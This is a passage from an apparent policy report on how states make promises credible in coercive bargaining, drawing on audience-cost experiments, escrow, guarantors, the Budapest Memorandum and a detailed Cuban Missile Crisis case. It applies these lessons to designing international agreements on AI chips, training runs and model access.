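That penalty is modest when the leader had promised to hold back. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) asked 2,226 Americans to judge how a president handled one foreign country's invasion of another. When the president threatened to intervene and then did, 53 percent approved, compared with 41 percent when the president promised to stay out and then sent troops, a penalty of 12 points. The penalty for backing down from a threat was 22 points. If the president cited new information as the reason for breaking the promise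 to stay out, approval rose to 51 percent, reducing the penalty to 2 points. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (Takei and Paolino, 2022) repeated the experiment in 2021 and found no penalty for breaking the promise, but still found one for backing down from the threat.

In an AI agreement, new information would be an easy excuse for breaking the promise. A government that wanted to sabotage a rival's data centres could cite fresh intelligence about hidden chips, and the public could rarely check it. People also care about the policy itself, as Chaudoin points out in *Promises or policies?*, so voters frightened of a rival's AI might welcome the sabotage whatever their leader had promised. Precise wording should help a little. Levy and colleagues suspect that many respondents took "stay out" to mean "stay out for now". A pledge that states what would release the coercer from it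 and who decides whether that has happened leaves less room for that reading.

A broken promise can also damage a state's reputation abroad. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested this in May 2024 by asking 1,515 American adults about a future military build-up by either China or Japan. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. For China, reading this lowered belief in the country's future commitments by 0.40 on a four-point scale, and the share of respondents who thought they would believe those commitments fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by only 0.16, and the share fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

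The experiment held the build-up constant and varied only whether it broke a promise, so the breach, not the aggressive act, caused the loss of belief. The damage was less consistent on other measures, and respondents were not clearly less willing to work with either government. If the pattern holds more widely, a broken American promise would hurt Washington least among its allies, whose help it would need to enforce an AI agreement. The respondents in all these surveys were Americans, so the results provide little evidence of how much a broken promise would hurt leaders in Beijing.

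Audience costs work mainly by revealing what a government wants now, but a target that is about to weaken itself worries about what the coercer will want afterwards. *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* finds that audience costs make conflict less likely only where this worry about future intentions is not the main concern. A public pledge is therefore least useful to a coercer when the target has the most to lose by complying.

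### Treaties and legislation

Martin (2010) notes in *International Institutions* that an institution can influence states by committing them or by serving as a costly signal. A treaty can do some of both. A government that spends months getting one ratified shows that it takes the matter seriously, and leaving the treaty later has worse consequences than going back on a promise made in a speech.

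Even so, governments usually leave themselves a way out of their promises. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that leaders avoid tying their hands so that they can stay out of the wrong war. Every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough for signatories to stay out of an ally's war without violating the treaty. Reiter studied promises to fight, and governments may accept stricter wording in a promise not to attack. But a government that sees a rival's AI project as a mortal danger will want to keep the option of attacking the project, and will probably look for similar loopholes.

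American practice shows that ratification gives little protection against withdrawal. In 1972 the Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, by 88 votes to 2. The treaty let either side leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave that notice in December 2001, and the United States left without a vote in Congress. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty, so President Trump could leave it even more easily.

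The notice period can still matter, and a designer should base its length on how long the target would need to recover what it gave up. Six months' warning protects a target fairly well if it can restart a halted training run within weeks, but gives almost no protection if it has dismantled a chip factory that takes years to rebuild.

Legislation can last longer, because repealing a law takes new votes. If a statute took away the president's power to impose a particular penalty, a later president would need Congress to restore that power before using it. Drafting such a statute is awkward because American presidents can restrict chip exports under one law and freeze foreign assets under another, so a statute that limited only one of these powers would leave the other available. The statute would also slow the coercer's response if the target cheated. In China, the Communist Party controls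 the legislature, so a statute would add little to the leadership's word, but Chinese leaders do not face elections that might replace them with an opponent of the agreement.

### Hostages and escrow

Reiter recounts that enemies in the Peloponnesian War exchanged hostages to support a peace agreement. A side that broke the agreement could expect the other to kill the hostages it had given. The usual modern form is escrow, in which one party places something valuable with a holder, who returns it or gives it away according to agreed conditions. In Quek's terms, escrow is a reducible cost, because the owner gives up the valuable item first and recovers it by complying.

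A hostage must be worth more to its owner than the owner would gain by betrayal, with a margin for the chance that the owner would get it back anyway. In the earlier example, the coercer stood to gain 20 from sabotage, and a deposit of 30 was enough to stop it. But if the coercer sees an even chance that the holder will accept its excuses and return the deposit, it expects to lose only 15 by breaking its promise. The deposit would then have to exceed 40.

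If the target holds the deposit, it does not depend on anyone else, but it may want to keep the deposit and can do so by falsely accusing the coercer of a violation. In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson suggested choosing hostages that matter a great deal to the giver and little to the holder. Cash is unsuitable because the holder values it too, and the same would be true of AI chips that either side could use. The parties could also agree to destroy the deposit after a violation instead of handing it over, so that nobody profits from a false accusation.

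A third party has less reason to cheat than either side, provided that neither can pressure it. The 1981 agreement that freed 52 American hostages from Iran worked this way. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria released the money for the agreed payments once it had certified that the Americans had left Iran, so neither government had to act first and trust the other to follow. The $6 billion in Iranian funds that went to Qatar in 2023 was less secure, because Washington could still press Qatar to freeze it again.

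Setting the deposit's return date is also difficult. In the Algerian case the exchange was over within hours, and afterwards there was nothing left to protect. A promise not to sabotage data centres might have to hold for decades. If the coercer recovers its deposit after five years and would still gain 20 by attacking, the deposit stops deterring an attack on that day. Returning the deposit in stages makes sense only if the gain from attacking shrinks too, for instance because the target has regained the ability to defend itself. A coercer that doubts it will ever recover the deposit also has a reason to break its promise, since it no longer loses anything by doing so.

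Unlike a pledge, a deposit can deter a new government that doesn't feel bound by what its predecessor said, because that government would forfeit the same assets if it broke the promise. The new government may care less about those assets, though, so the parties should pick something that any likely successor would miss.

### Guarantors

When neither side can make its promises believable, a third party can agree to enforce them. The strongest evidence for this comes from civil wars. Between 1940 and 1990, negotiation ended 55 percent of wars between states but only 20 percent of civil wars, according to *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997). Yet the fighters in civil wars were often willing to talk. They held formal peace negotiations in 17 of the 41 civil wars that Walter examined, and in nearly all of those they at least drafted a ceasefire.

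Walter's explanation is that ending a civil war requires at least one side to disband its army. States that make peace with each other keep their forces and can fight again if the other side cheats. A rebel group that has handed in its weapons can neither enforce the deal nor survive an attack. Disarming in small reciprocal steps only delays the problem, because each side eventually becomes unable to defend itself, and its enemy can wait until then to attack. In Sudan, the Anya Nya rebels would not sign a peace agreement until the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, personally guaranteed their safety.

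Walter found that negotiations always succeeded where an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed where none did. The guarantees may not fully explain this, since outsiders may prefer to back settlements that already look likely to hold. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* examines whether settlements need forceful guarantees at all. El Salvador's government and rebels made peace in 1992 with United Nations observers in the country but no outside army to enforce the terms.

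Walter argues that to be believed, a guarantor needs its own interest in the outcome, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and some visible proof of resolve. Troops already in place can supply that proof, and so can a small force whose deaths would draw in the rest of the guarantor's forces, which is how Walter describes Britain's role in Zimbabwe. Reiter doubts that governments deploy such tripwires to bind themselves, so a cautious target would want to see enough troops to enforce the guarantee.

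Whether an AI agreement needs a guarantor depends on what the parties give up. If the United States and China capped their training runs, both would keep their armies and nuclear weapons, so they would resemble Walter's states more than her rebels. The comparison with rebels becomes closer if cheating could give one side a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals without serious risk, because the side that had complied might be unable to recover. No third country is strong enough to punish either the United States or China, but outsiders could hold deposits or judge complaints, and a coalition might protect a smaller state that had complied.

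### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, although Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia and to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum on security assurances in Budapest on 5 December 1994.

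The three governments promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders. They would not threaten or use force against it except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter, would not coerce it economically, and would not use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state. If Ukraine faced aggression or a threat of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", they would immediately ask the UN Security Council to help it. They would consult if questions arose about any of these commitments.

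In the Budapest Memorandum, no signatory promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted that the English text say "assurances" because they reserved "guarantees" for commitments to allies, although the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that means "guarantees". The memorandum sets no penalty for a violation and names no one to judge whether one has occurred. Russia, the signatory most likely to attack, also had a veto in the UN Security Council.

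Ukraine had given up the last of the warheads by mid-1996. In February and March 2014, Russian troops seized Crimea. Russia annexed it, then backed an armed uprising in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultations the memorandum provided for. American and British ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister did not join them. President Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution had produced a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea, and Western governments imposed sanctions.

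On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine, and the next day it vetoed another UN Security Council resolution. The United States and Britain supplied weapons and money but sent no troops to fight, and the Budapest Memorandum did not oblige them to. Western governments also froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, more than most escrow schemes could raise. But the 1994 memorandum had not made those reserves forfeit if Russia broke its promise, so Russia could discount the risk of losing them.

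The memorandum fails most of Walter's tests. The United States and Britain had some interest in Ukraine's survival, but they had placed no forces there and were unwilling to fight a nuclear power for it. This does not mean Ukraine should have kept the warheads. It could not readily have used them, its economy was collapsing, and nobody was offering it a real guarantee. Russia refrained from open invasion for 19 years, so the promise may have had some value while relations were tolerable. Russia broke it once it wanted Ukrainian territory more than it feared the consequences, which the memorandum had done almost nothing to increase.

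### Comparing the devices

An agreement can combine several devices. For example, a treaty can define the violation, a deposit can serve as the penalty, and a third party can decide when the deposit is forfeited. Durability is especially important because an AI agreement would have to outlast the leaders who sign it.

| Device | What does betrayal cost? | How visible is it? | Does it survive a change of government? | Does it depend on outsiders? |
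|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk or installment spending | Nothing extra | The spending is usually visible | Money already spent cannot come back, but it binds no one | No |
| Public pledge | Some approval at home and trust abroad, less if the leader has an excuse | High, if the terms are precise | Poorly, since a successor can disown it | Partly, on foreign opinion |
| Treaty | Reputation, and the other side's compliance | High, especially with a notice period | Moderately, though a US president can withdraw | Little |
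| Legislation | The votes and time needed for repeal | High where lawmaking is open | Well in a divided legislature, poorly where one party controls it | No |
| Escrow with the target | The deposit | High | Well, if successors also value the deposit | No, but the target may keep it |
| Escrow with a third party | The deposit, if the holder enforces the terms | High | Well, if the holder also stays independent | Heavily |
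| Guarantor | Punishment by the guarantor | High if its forces are in place, low if it has given only its word | Only if the guarantor's own commitment also lasts | Entirely |

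## A worked case in the settlement of the Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban Missile Crisis with two American promises, one public and one secret. No deposit, guarantor or ratified treaty backed either promise. Most of the letters and cables are now public, so we can compare what each side asked for with what it eventually received.

The Soviet Union had secretly installed nuclear missiles in Cuba, which was led by its ally Fidel Castro. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the United States knew about the missiles and was determined to remove the threat, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. The US Navy then imposed a blockade, which Washington called a quarantine, to stop further arms shipments. The blockade could keep new missiles out, but those already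 on the island would leave only if the Soviet Union withdrew them or the United States destroyed them. Kennedy's main demand, that the Soviet Union withdraw the missiles, was therefore compellent.

### The offers of 26 and 27 October

In a private letter of 26 October, published as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev wrote that only the threat of an attack had led him to arm Cuba. He had reason to stress this motive, since a promise not to invade would let him present a withdrawal as a success. But the fear had some basis, because the United States had backed a failed landing by Cuban exiles the year before. Khrushchev noted that Kennedy had once denied preparing an invasion, but had also promised to help the exiles against Castro's government. So a general statement of peaceful intent did not satisfy him.

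In his letter, Khrushchev asked for an assurance that the United States would not attack Cuba and would restrain others from doing so. In return, Soviet ships would carry no more arms to the island, and the Soviet "military specialists" in Cuba would no longer be needed. He hinted that the missiles could go too, but did not quite offer to remove them.

The next day Khrushchev publicly made a more precise offer that demanded more of the United States. In his *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, he agreed to remove the weapons if the United States removed its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union. The United States had stationed them there under a NATO decision.

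Kennedy answered that evening and released his letter to the press. The *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962) accepted a version of the first offer and left out the Jupiters. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, dealt with them in a private meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

| Part of the bargain | Khrushchev, 26 October | Khrushchev, 27 October | Kennedy's public reply | Robert Kennedy in private, as Dobrynin reported it |
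|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet step | No more arms shipments | Remove the missiles | Stop work, disable the weapons, then remove them | Stop work and make the missiles unusable |
| Promise about Cuba | No attack, and restrain others | No invasion, no interference in Cuba's internal affairs, and restrain others | No invasion | No invasion |
| Jupiters in Turkey | Not mentioned | Remove them, by public declaration | Not mentioned | Remove them in four to five months, in secret |
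| Verification | None | Inspectors in both Cuba and Turkey, if those governments agree | UN supervision in Cuba | International control |
| Timing | None | A month at most | Soviet steps first | An answer the next day |

Kennedy's public promise was narrower than the one Khrushchev had requested. It covered invasion, but not sabotage or other interference in Cuba. It would also take effect only once the United Nations had arranged to verify Soviet compliance. Khrushchev had said inspectors would need Cuba's permission, and nobody had yet obtained it.

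### Two records of one meeting

Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin on the evening of 27 October, hours after an American U-2 spy plane was shot down over Cuba and its pilot killed. Dobrynin reported the meeting to Moscow that night in the *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Robert Kennedy wrote his own account for the secretary of state three days later, in the *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962).

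Robert Kennedy's and Dobrynin's accounts agree that the United States was ready to destroy the missile bases by force and wanted Khrushchev's answer the next day. The deadline was for a commitment to remove the missiles, since nobody could have shipped them home by then. Robert Kennedy recalled saying that this was a statement of fact, not an ultimatum. In Dobrynin's version, it was only a request from a president whose generals were pressing him to fight. Either wording let the Soviet government answer in time without admitting that it had obeyed an order.

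Dobrynin's and Robert Kennedy's accounts conflict over the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Dobrynin reported that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in removing them, as long as nobody discussed it in public. Kennedy wrote that he had ruled out any deal. His memorandum also said that the matter could be resolved satisfactorily in four or five months, but someone later crossed that sentence out by hand.

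Dobrynin's account is more reliable on this point. Robert Kennedy published nothing more explicit in his lifetime, and his posthumous memoir also denied a deal. But Theodore Sorensen, the presidential speechwriter who edited the memoir, admitted in 1989 that the original diary had been "very explicit" about the trade and that he had removed the passage. Sorensen is a good witness because he was correcting a story he had helped to spread. The National Security Archive reprints his admission alongside the competing accounts.

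The two accounts also describe different promises about Cuba. In Robert Kennedy's memorandum, the United States would prevent an invasion from its soil only if Castro and his allies stopped subversive activities elsewhere in Latin America. Neither Dobrynin's cable nor the president's letter contains that condition. Moscow may therefore have thought the promise was firmer than Washington intended.

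Khrushchev accepted on 28 October. He announced that he had ordered his officers to dismantle the missiles, crate them and return them to the Soviet Union. In public he cited only Kennedy's assurance about Cuba.

### What each side feared would follow

The bargain affected several terms in the compliance condition. Under the threat to bomb the bases, Khrushchev faced a high chance of punishment if he refused, r, and a very large punishment, P, since bombing could lead to nuclear war. The pledge not to invade was meant to lower the chance, q, that the United States would attack Cuba even after the missiles had gone. Removing the Jupiters was a reward, W, and Khrushchev had to judge the chance, s, that the United States would deliver it.

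The Americans also had fears. Soviet officials had assured them, in public and in private, that there would be no such missiles in Cuba, so the Americans expected the Soviets to deceive them again.

| Fear | What was supposed to answer it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet: the United States would invade Cuba once the missiles had gone | The public pledge | No invasion followed, but Washington never made the pledge formal |
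| Soviet: the Jupiters would stay | Robert Kennedy's oral promise | The last one in Turkey came down in April 1963 |
| Soviet: a later president would disown the pledge | Nothing | President Nixon's government reaffirmed it in 1970 |
| American: work on the bases would continue during talks | The demand that work stop first | Khrushchev ordered a halt on 28 October |
| American: the Soviet Union would hide missiles or bring them back | UN supervision | Castro refused to admit inspectors |
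| American: the Soviet Union would reveal the Jupiter trade | A warning that disclosure would cancel it | The trade stayed out of public view for years |

Khrushchev began to comply when he had received only promises. He could take that risk more safely than most targets can, because the Soviet Union would still have most of its nuclear weapons after the missiles left Cuba. In his letter of 26 October, he had reminded Kennedy that the Soviet Union would respond to any attack in kind. Cuba was more exposed, but Castro had no part in the negotiations.

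### Why the missile trade was secret

The official reason for keeping the trade secret, which Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin, was that NATO had approved the Jupiters and a sudden American decision to trade them away under pressure would damage the alliance. Allies might conclude that Washington would sacrifice their security to protect itself. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) adds that the Kennedys wanted to protect their political reputations.

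Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing. In a confidential *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), dated 28 October, he wrote that the terms he had just accepted in public took account of the agreement on Turkey. Dobrynin delivered the letter the next day, and on 30 October Robert Kennedy made him take it back. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962) reports that Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding but said such a letter could irreparably harm his career if it ever surfaced.

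The letter would have been a useful hostage because Moscow could have published it if the Jupiters had stayed in Turkey. Without it, Khrushchev had to rely on Robert Kennedy's word, the names of two other officials who knew of the understanding, and one precedent. Earlier in 1962, President Kennedy had kept an oral promise to withdraw some American troops from Thailand. Dobrynin took the letter back because he thought refusing would only weaken what Robert Kennedy had just confirmed.

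Robert Kennedy also left a different account of this meeting. In the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), he repeats that there could never be a deal over Turkey, and Dobrynin agrees. If the letter merely misdescribed the conversation, it is hard to see why he needed to return it, since his brother could have corrected it in a reply. Robert Kennedy said that a reply would have displeased Moscow and complicated matters.

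Secrecy let Kennedy offer something he felt unable to offer in public, and do it within a day. It also made the offer less valuable to Khrushchev. Sorensen recalled that Kennedy expected the promise to help Khrushchev with his colleagues in the Soviet leadership. But Khrushchev could tell only them about the Jupiters, and the rest of the world saw him withdraw his missiles for a vague pledge about Cuba.

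Keeping the trade secret required a good deal of lying. Kennedy told former presidents Eisenhower and Truman that he had rejected it. He also secretly edited a magazine article in which an unnamed official accused Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich" because he had favoured exchanging bases. According to the historian Gregg Herken, Kennedy wrote that line himself. The same article made famous a remark attributed to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the Soviets had blinked.

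For 25 years, the public story was that Kennedy had stood firm and Khrushchev had given way. Anyone who relied on it to plan for the next crisis would have overestimated what threats alone can do and seen little reason to prepare an offer. It is hard to show how often the story misled later governments, because officials seldom record what shaped their instincts. But the National Security Archive shows that the president and his aides deliberately removed the evidence that would have corrected it.

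### Castro's refusal and the unfinished pledge

The verification terms were the first part of the settlement to fail. Khrushchev had offered inspection subject to Cuba's consent, but Castro would not let international inspectors into the country. American officials had to rely on reconnaissance flights and other intelligence. *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* (Coleman 2007) describes how uneasy they remained. Rusk wondered aloud whether the promised withdrawal might be a gigantic hoax. American preparations for an invasion peaked on 15 November, more than two weeks after Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles.

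The two governments also had to settle which weapons the bargain covered. Khrushchev had agreed to remove whatever the United States regarded as offensive, and Washington insisted that this included Soviet bombers. He gave them up too, and Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November. When a target lets the coercer define what it must surrender, the coercer is likely to demand more.

Kennedy, meanwhile, grew more reluctant to make his pledge formal, according to Deseret News' *Documents show JFK retreated from his pledge not to invade Cuba*, which draws on records the State Department later declassified. In November he wrote to Khrushchev that nobody need fear an invasion "while matters take their present favorable course." He told his National Security Council that he wanted to keep the right to invade if civil war broke out in Cuba, if guerrillas became active elsewhere in Latin America,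 or if offensive weapons returned. He did not intend to break his word to the Soviet Union, but he would not give Castro an "invulnerable base." At one point he said he would rather have Soviet troops stay in Cuba than give a formal assurance.

Soviet diplomats objected that so many exceptions would let the United States attack whenever it chose. On 11 December Khrushchev asked Kennedy to confirm the pledge at the United Nations and to put it in documents that both governments would register there. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had removed its weapons openly and ahead of time. The American commitment was long-term, so Washington could not demonstrate its compliance in the same way. Khrushchev also hoped that the pledge would outlast Kennedy's presidency. Kennedy replied that he still needed adequate assurance that the weapons had gone and would not return, and that Cuba would not attack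 its neighbours.

Kennedy had made his pledge depend on UN arrangements, so Castro could keep it from taking full effect by refusing them. Castro's refusal also gave Washington a legitimate reason to avoid a commitment it no longer wanted to make. The American and Soviet governments never agreed on a final text. A 1970 memorandum that the State Department later published describes the understanding as implicit and "never formally buttoned down," but adds that both sides had kept to it.

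### How the Jupiters left Turkey

The secret promise fared better, although it too depended on an ally that had not been consulted. The National Security Archive (2023) has reconstructed how the Kennedy administration kept it without telling Turkey about the trade. American officials described the removal of the Jupiters as modernisation, since submarines carrying newer Polaris missiles would patrol the Mediterranean instead and would be much harder to attack.

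Turkey's foreign minister accepted the removal of the Jupiter missiles in January 1963, but its military commanders resisted. In March an American general went to Ankara to negotiate with them. The White House reversed planned cuts in military aid, promised early delivery of fighter-bombers, and agreed to send a Polaris submarine to visit the port of Izmir. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, just under six months after Robert Kennedy had promised to remove them within four or five. The Americans also removed the Jupiters from Italy, although Kennedy and Dobrynin had never discussed those, because removing only the ones in Turkey would have looked suspicious.

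Even the Pentagon lawyer who managed the removal did not know its purpose. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had told him not to ask. The lawyer later insisted in an interview that the removal had nothing to do with the missile crisis. When a promise is secret, an official's sincere denial may therefore be weak evidence that it was never made.

The United States compensated Turkey for cooperating and had months to do so, whereas the Soviet Union made a promise on Castro's behalf within days, and he had little reason to help. Criss argues in *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey* that the crisis hurt Turkey's relations with the United States and Cuba's with the Soviet Union, because Turkey and Cuba each had to reconsider how far they could depend on their protector.

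### The pledge in 1970 and 2026

In August 1970 a Soviet diplomat, Yuli Vorontsov, asked Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, to confirm that the understanding still held. An oral statement would be enough, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1970). Three days later Kissinger reaffirmed the understanding and said that the United States would not use military force to change Cuba's system of government. He took the Soviet commitment to exclude nuclear weapons and offensive weapons of any kind.

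Within weeks, reconnaissance photographs showed what looked like a Soviet submarine base under construction at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's southern coast. Kissinger informed Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, and Nixon wrote on it that he wanted options for putting missiles in Turkey or a submarine base in the Black Sea, as something to trade. The letters of 1962 did not mention submarines. When Dobrynin asked whether the base violated the understanding, Kissinger replied that it did, but called the question legalistic. He offered to treat the affair as a training exercise if the ships left. The tender, a ship that services submarines, left on 10 October.

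An informal promise had lasted through two changes of president and given both governments a standard to appeal to, but its wording did not settle the dispute. The Soviet Union withdrew the ship when it was under American pressure and had an easy way out. The understanding may have helped only by making the American complaint look reasonable.

The pledge has had weaker backing since the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. In September 2026, Euronews' *The US lays groundwork for possible military action in Cuba* (2026) relayed a CBS News report that Washington was preparing for such action. An invasion would go against what Kennedy promised and Kissinger repeated. But the United States made the promise to a government that no longer exists, left its conditions unsettled and never submitted it to the Senate. Cuba, which the pledge protected, was not a party to it. When the report appeared, the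 United States had not invaded Cuba for nearly 64 years, though other reasons, such as the burden of occupying the island, may explain much of that restraint.

### How much the trade mattered

In *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein notes that most commentators thought Kennedy had triumphed through careful threats and diplomacy, while critics thought he had risked nuclear war unnecessarily. Since the trade became public, historians have disagreed about whether Khrushchev would have withdrawn the missiles without it.

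The best argument that Khrushchev would have withdrawn his missiles without the Jupiter offer is the timing. On 26 October he asked only for a pledge about Cuba. A chronology by JFK: The Last Speech, *As Seen by the US*, dates his decision to remove at least some of the missiles to 25 October, two days before anyone offered to remove the Jupiters. American officials also thought they were giving up very little. Rusk considered the Jupiters irrelevant because they were due to leave anyway, and Khrushchev later described the American promise to remove them as symbolic because they were obsolete.

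The historians Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, whose commentary the National Security Archive reprints, believe that the missile trade and Robert Kennedy's conciliatory tone succeeded where threats alone might have failed. They point out that Kennedy told Dobrynin the Soviet Union would surely retaliate in Europe if the United States bombed the bases. Someone trying only to frighten Moscow would not have admitted that the attack would do his own side so much harm. Kennedy seems to have been asking for help in avoiding a war that neither government wanted. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) emphasises that Khrushchev announced his acceptance only hours after Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin.

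None of this is conclusive. Khrushchev could have decided in principle on 25 October to withdraw and still held out for better terms. His private letter of 28 October linked his acceptance to the Jupiters, but he was trying to hold Kennedy to the promise, which gave him reason to exaggerate the link. The trade probably made agreeing quicker and less humiliating for him but wasn't the main reason he agreed. A record of the Soviet leaders' discussion would strengthen that view if it showed them settling on withdrawal before they learned of Robert Kennedy's offer, and would overturn it if it showed them ready to refuse until the offer arrived.

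The public story is wrong whether or not the Jupiter missiles made a difference, because Khrushchev had asked for an assurance about Cuba from the beginning and received one before he gave way.

### What carries over to AI

Khrushchev's complaint of December 1962 applies directly to an AI agreement. A state can show that it has dismantled a computing cluster or halted a training run, but the coercer can never fully prove that it will not sabotage what remains. The target should therefore settle the wording of the assurance, including any exceptions, before it gives up its leverage, rather than afterwards, as Khrushchev tried and failed to do.

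The settlement is a weaker guide to verifying AI agreements. Medium-range missiles needed large launch sites that aircraft could photograph, and observers could count the missiles. Satellite photographs can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing, and a trained model can be copied. The shorter-range Soviet weapons in Cuba are a closer parallel. Some of their launchers could fire either conventional or nuclear warheads, and Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official at the time, thought it would have been very difficult or impossible to verify that no nuclear warheads remained. Coleman finds that Kennedy was more willing than many of his critics to accept that danger. He could accept it because those weapons could not reach American cities. A government that believed a small hidden AI project could give its rival a decisive strategic advantage would find a similar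 gap in verification much harder to accept.

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, counted only nine Americans who knew about the secret promise to withdraw the Jupiter missiles, and the president could order his own forces to carry it out. But private companies own most of the chips and models that an AI agreement would cover. Carrying out a secret promise to relax export controls would require published rules, licences and shipments, any of which could expose it. Governments could still keep an early offer confidential while they negotiated, but they should not count on hiding its fulfilment for 25 years.

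The parties to an AI agreement would also depend on allies, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did. An American promise to restore a target's access to advanced chipmaking equipment would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, where ASML is based. A promise of inspections would need the consent of every country hosting the relevant data centres. Negotiators should obtain that consent before they make an assurance depend on it, and agree on a substitute in case a host later refuses, so that one government outside the agreement cannot prevent the central promise from being fulfilled.

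## Choosing what to offer, from chips to model access

When Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms in October 1962, the United States no longer had to bomb Cuba, but it did have to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey and win Turkey over with aircraft and military aid. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), the political scientist David Baldwin described the general pattern, in which a country usually bears a greater burden from a promise if the other side complies and from a threat if the other side refuses.

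### Paying for success

Suppose a coercer would lose 50 units by punishing a target that refuses, and the same by rewarding one that complies. If the target has a 90 percent chance of complying, the coercer's expected loss is 5 with a threat and 45 with a reward. If the chance is only 20 percent, the expected loss is 40 with a threat and 10 with a reward. So the coercer can expect to lose little by making threats when most states would do as asked anyway, but rewards look better when the target will probably refuse.

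An average is a poor guide to a budget, though, because the coercer in this example will owe 50 if the agreement works and nothing if it doesn't, rather than 45. If the reward is a yearly supply of something, the coercer must deliver it every year. A government should therefore secure the money, goods or votes for the whole reward before offering it. Baldwin's argument suggests that governments used to making threats will neglect this, because they plan for refusal and have little cause to think about what they would owe a target that complied.

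According to Baldwin, a government that is unsure it will succeed tends to make smaller promises and larger threats. A smaller promise may not work. In the earlier example of the harsher posture, the target expected to lose 25 from the threat and 30 from complying, so a reward has to make up the difference of 5. If the target sees a 90 percent chance that the reward will arrive, a reward worth 6 is enough. If it sees a 50 percent chance, the reward must be worth more than 10. A coercer with a poor reputation therefore has to promise more, and to deliver more if it keeps its word.

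The coercer must also guess how much the target would lose by complying. Eaton and Engers point out in *Threats and Promises* that both threats and promises can be costly when the parties do not know each other's costs and benefits.

Rewards are especially expensive in an agreement with many members. Baldwin notes that in domestic law, punishing the few who disobey is much cheaper than rewarding the many who obey. Most countries have no project that an AI agreement would stop, so paying all of them would mostly reward restraint they would have shown anyway. The expensive rewards should go to states that give something up, though this may tempt others to start projects so they can be paid to stop.

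### What the target already expects

Baldwin argues that an offer counts as a reward only if it improves on what the target already expected. Baldwin's example is a $100 bonus, which is no reward to a worker who expected $200. Two proposals that look like incentives are threats to some of the states they would affect.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an international agency had found to comply with safeguards on frontier AI (the most capable systems). China, which already faces American export controls, would gain a way to get more chips. The United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which Belfield describes as large importers, could lose chips they expected to buy.

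The second proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* by Robert Trager and colleagues, is one of many reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Trager and colleagues would have an international organisation certify countries that meet its standards. Other states could then ban imports of goods made with the help of AI in uncertified countries. Most exporters already have access to those markets, so this too is mainly a threat to take something away.

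Such threats may still work, but Baldwin expects them to provoke more resistance than promises do and to make the target less cooperative on other issues. A coercer can also create something to offer by imposing a new trade restriction and then proposing to lift it, though the target would get back only what it had before.

### Comparing the rewards

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the possible benefits into three categories. A state can share the resources needed to build AI, such as chips, data and expertise. It can also share access to finished AI systems or the money made from them. Tariff cuts and wider market access fall outside these categories but could serve the same purpose.

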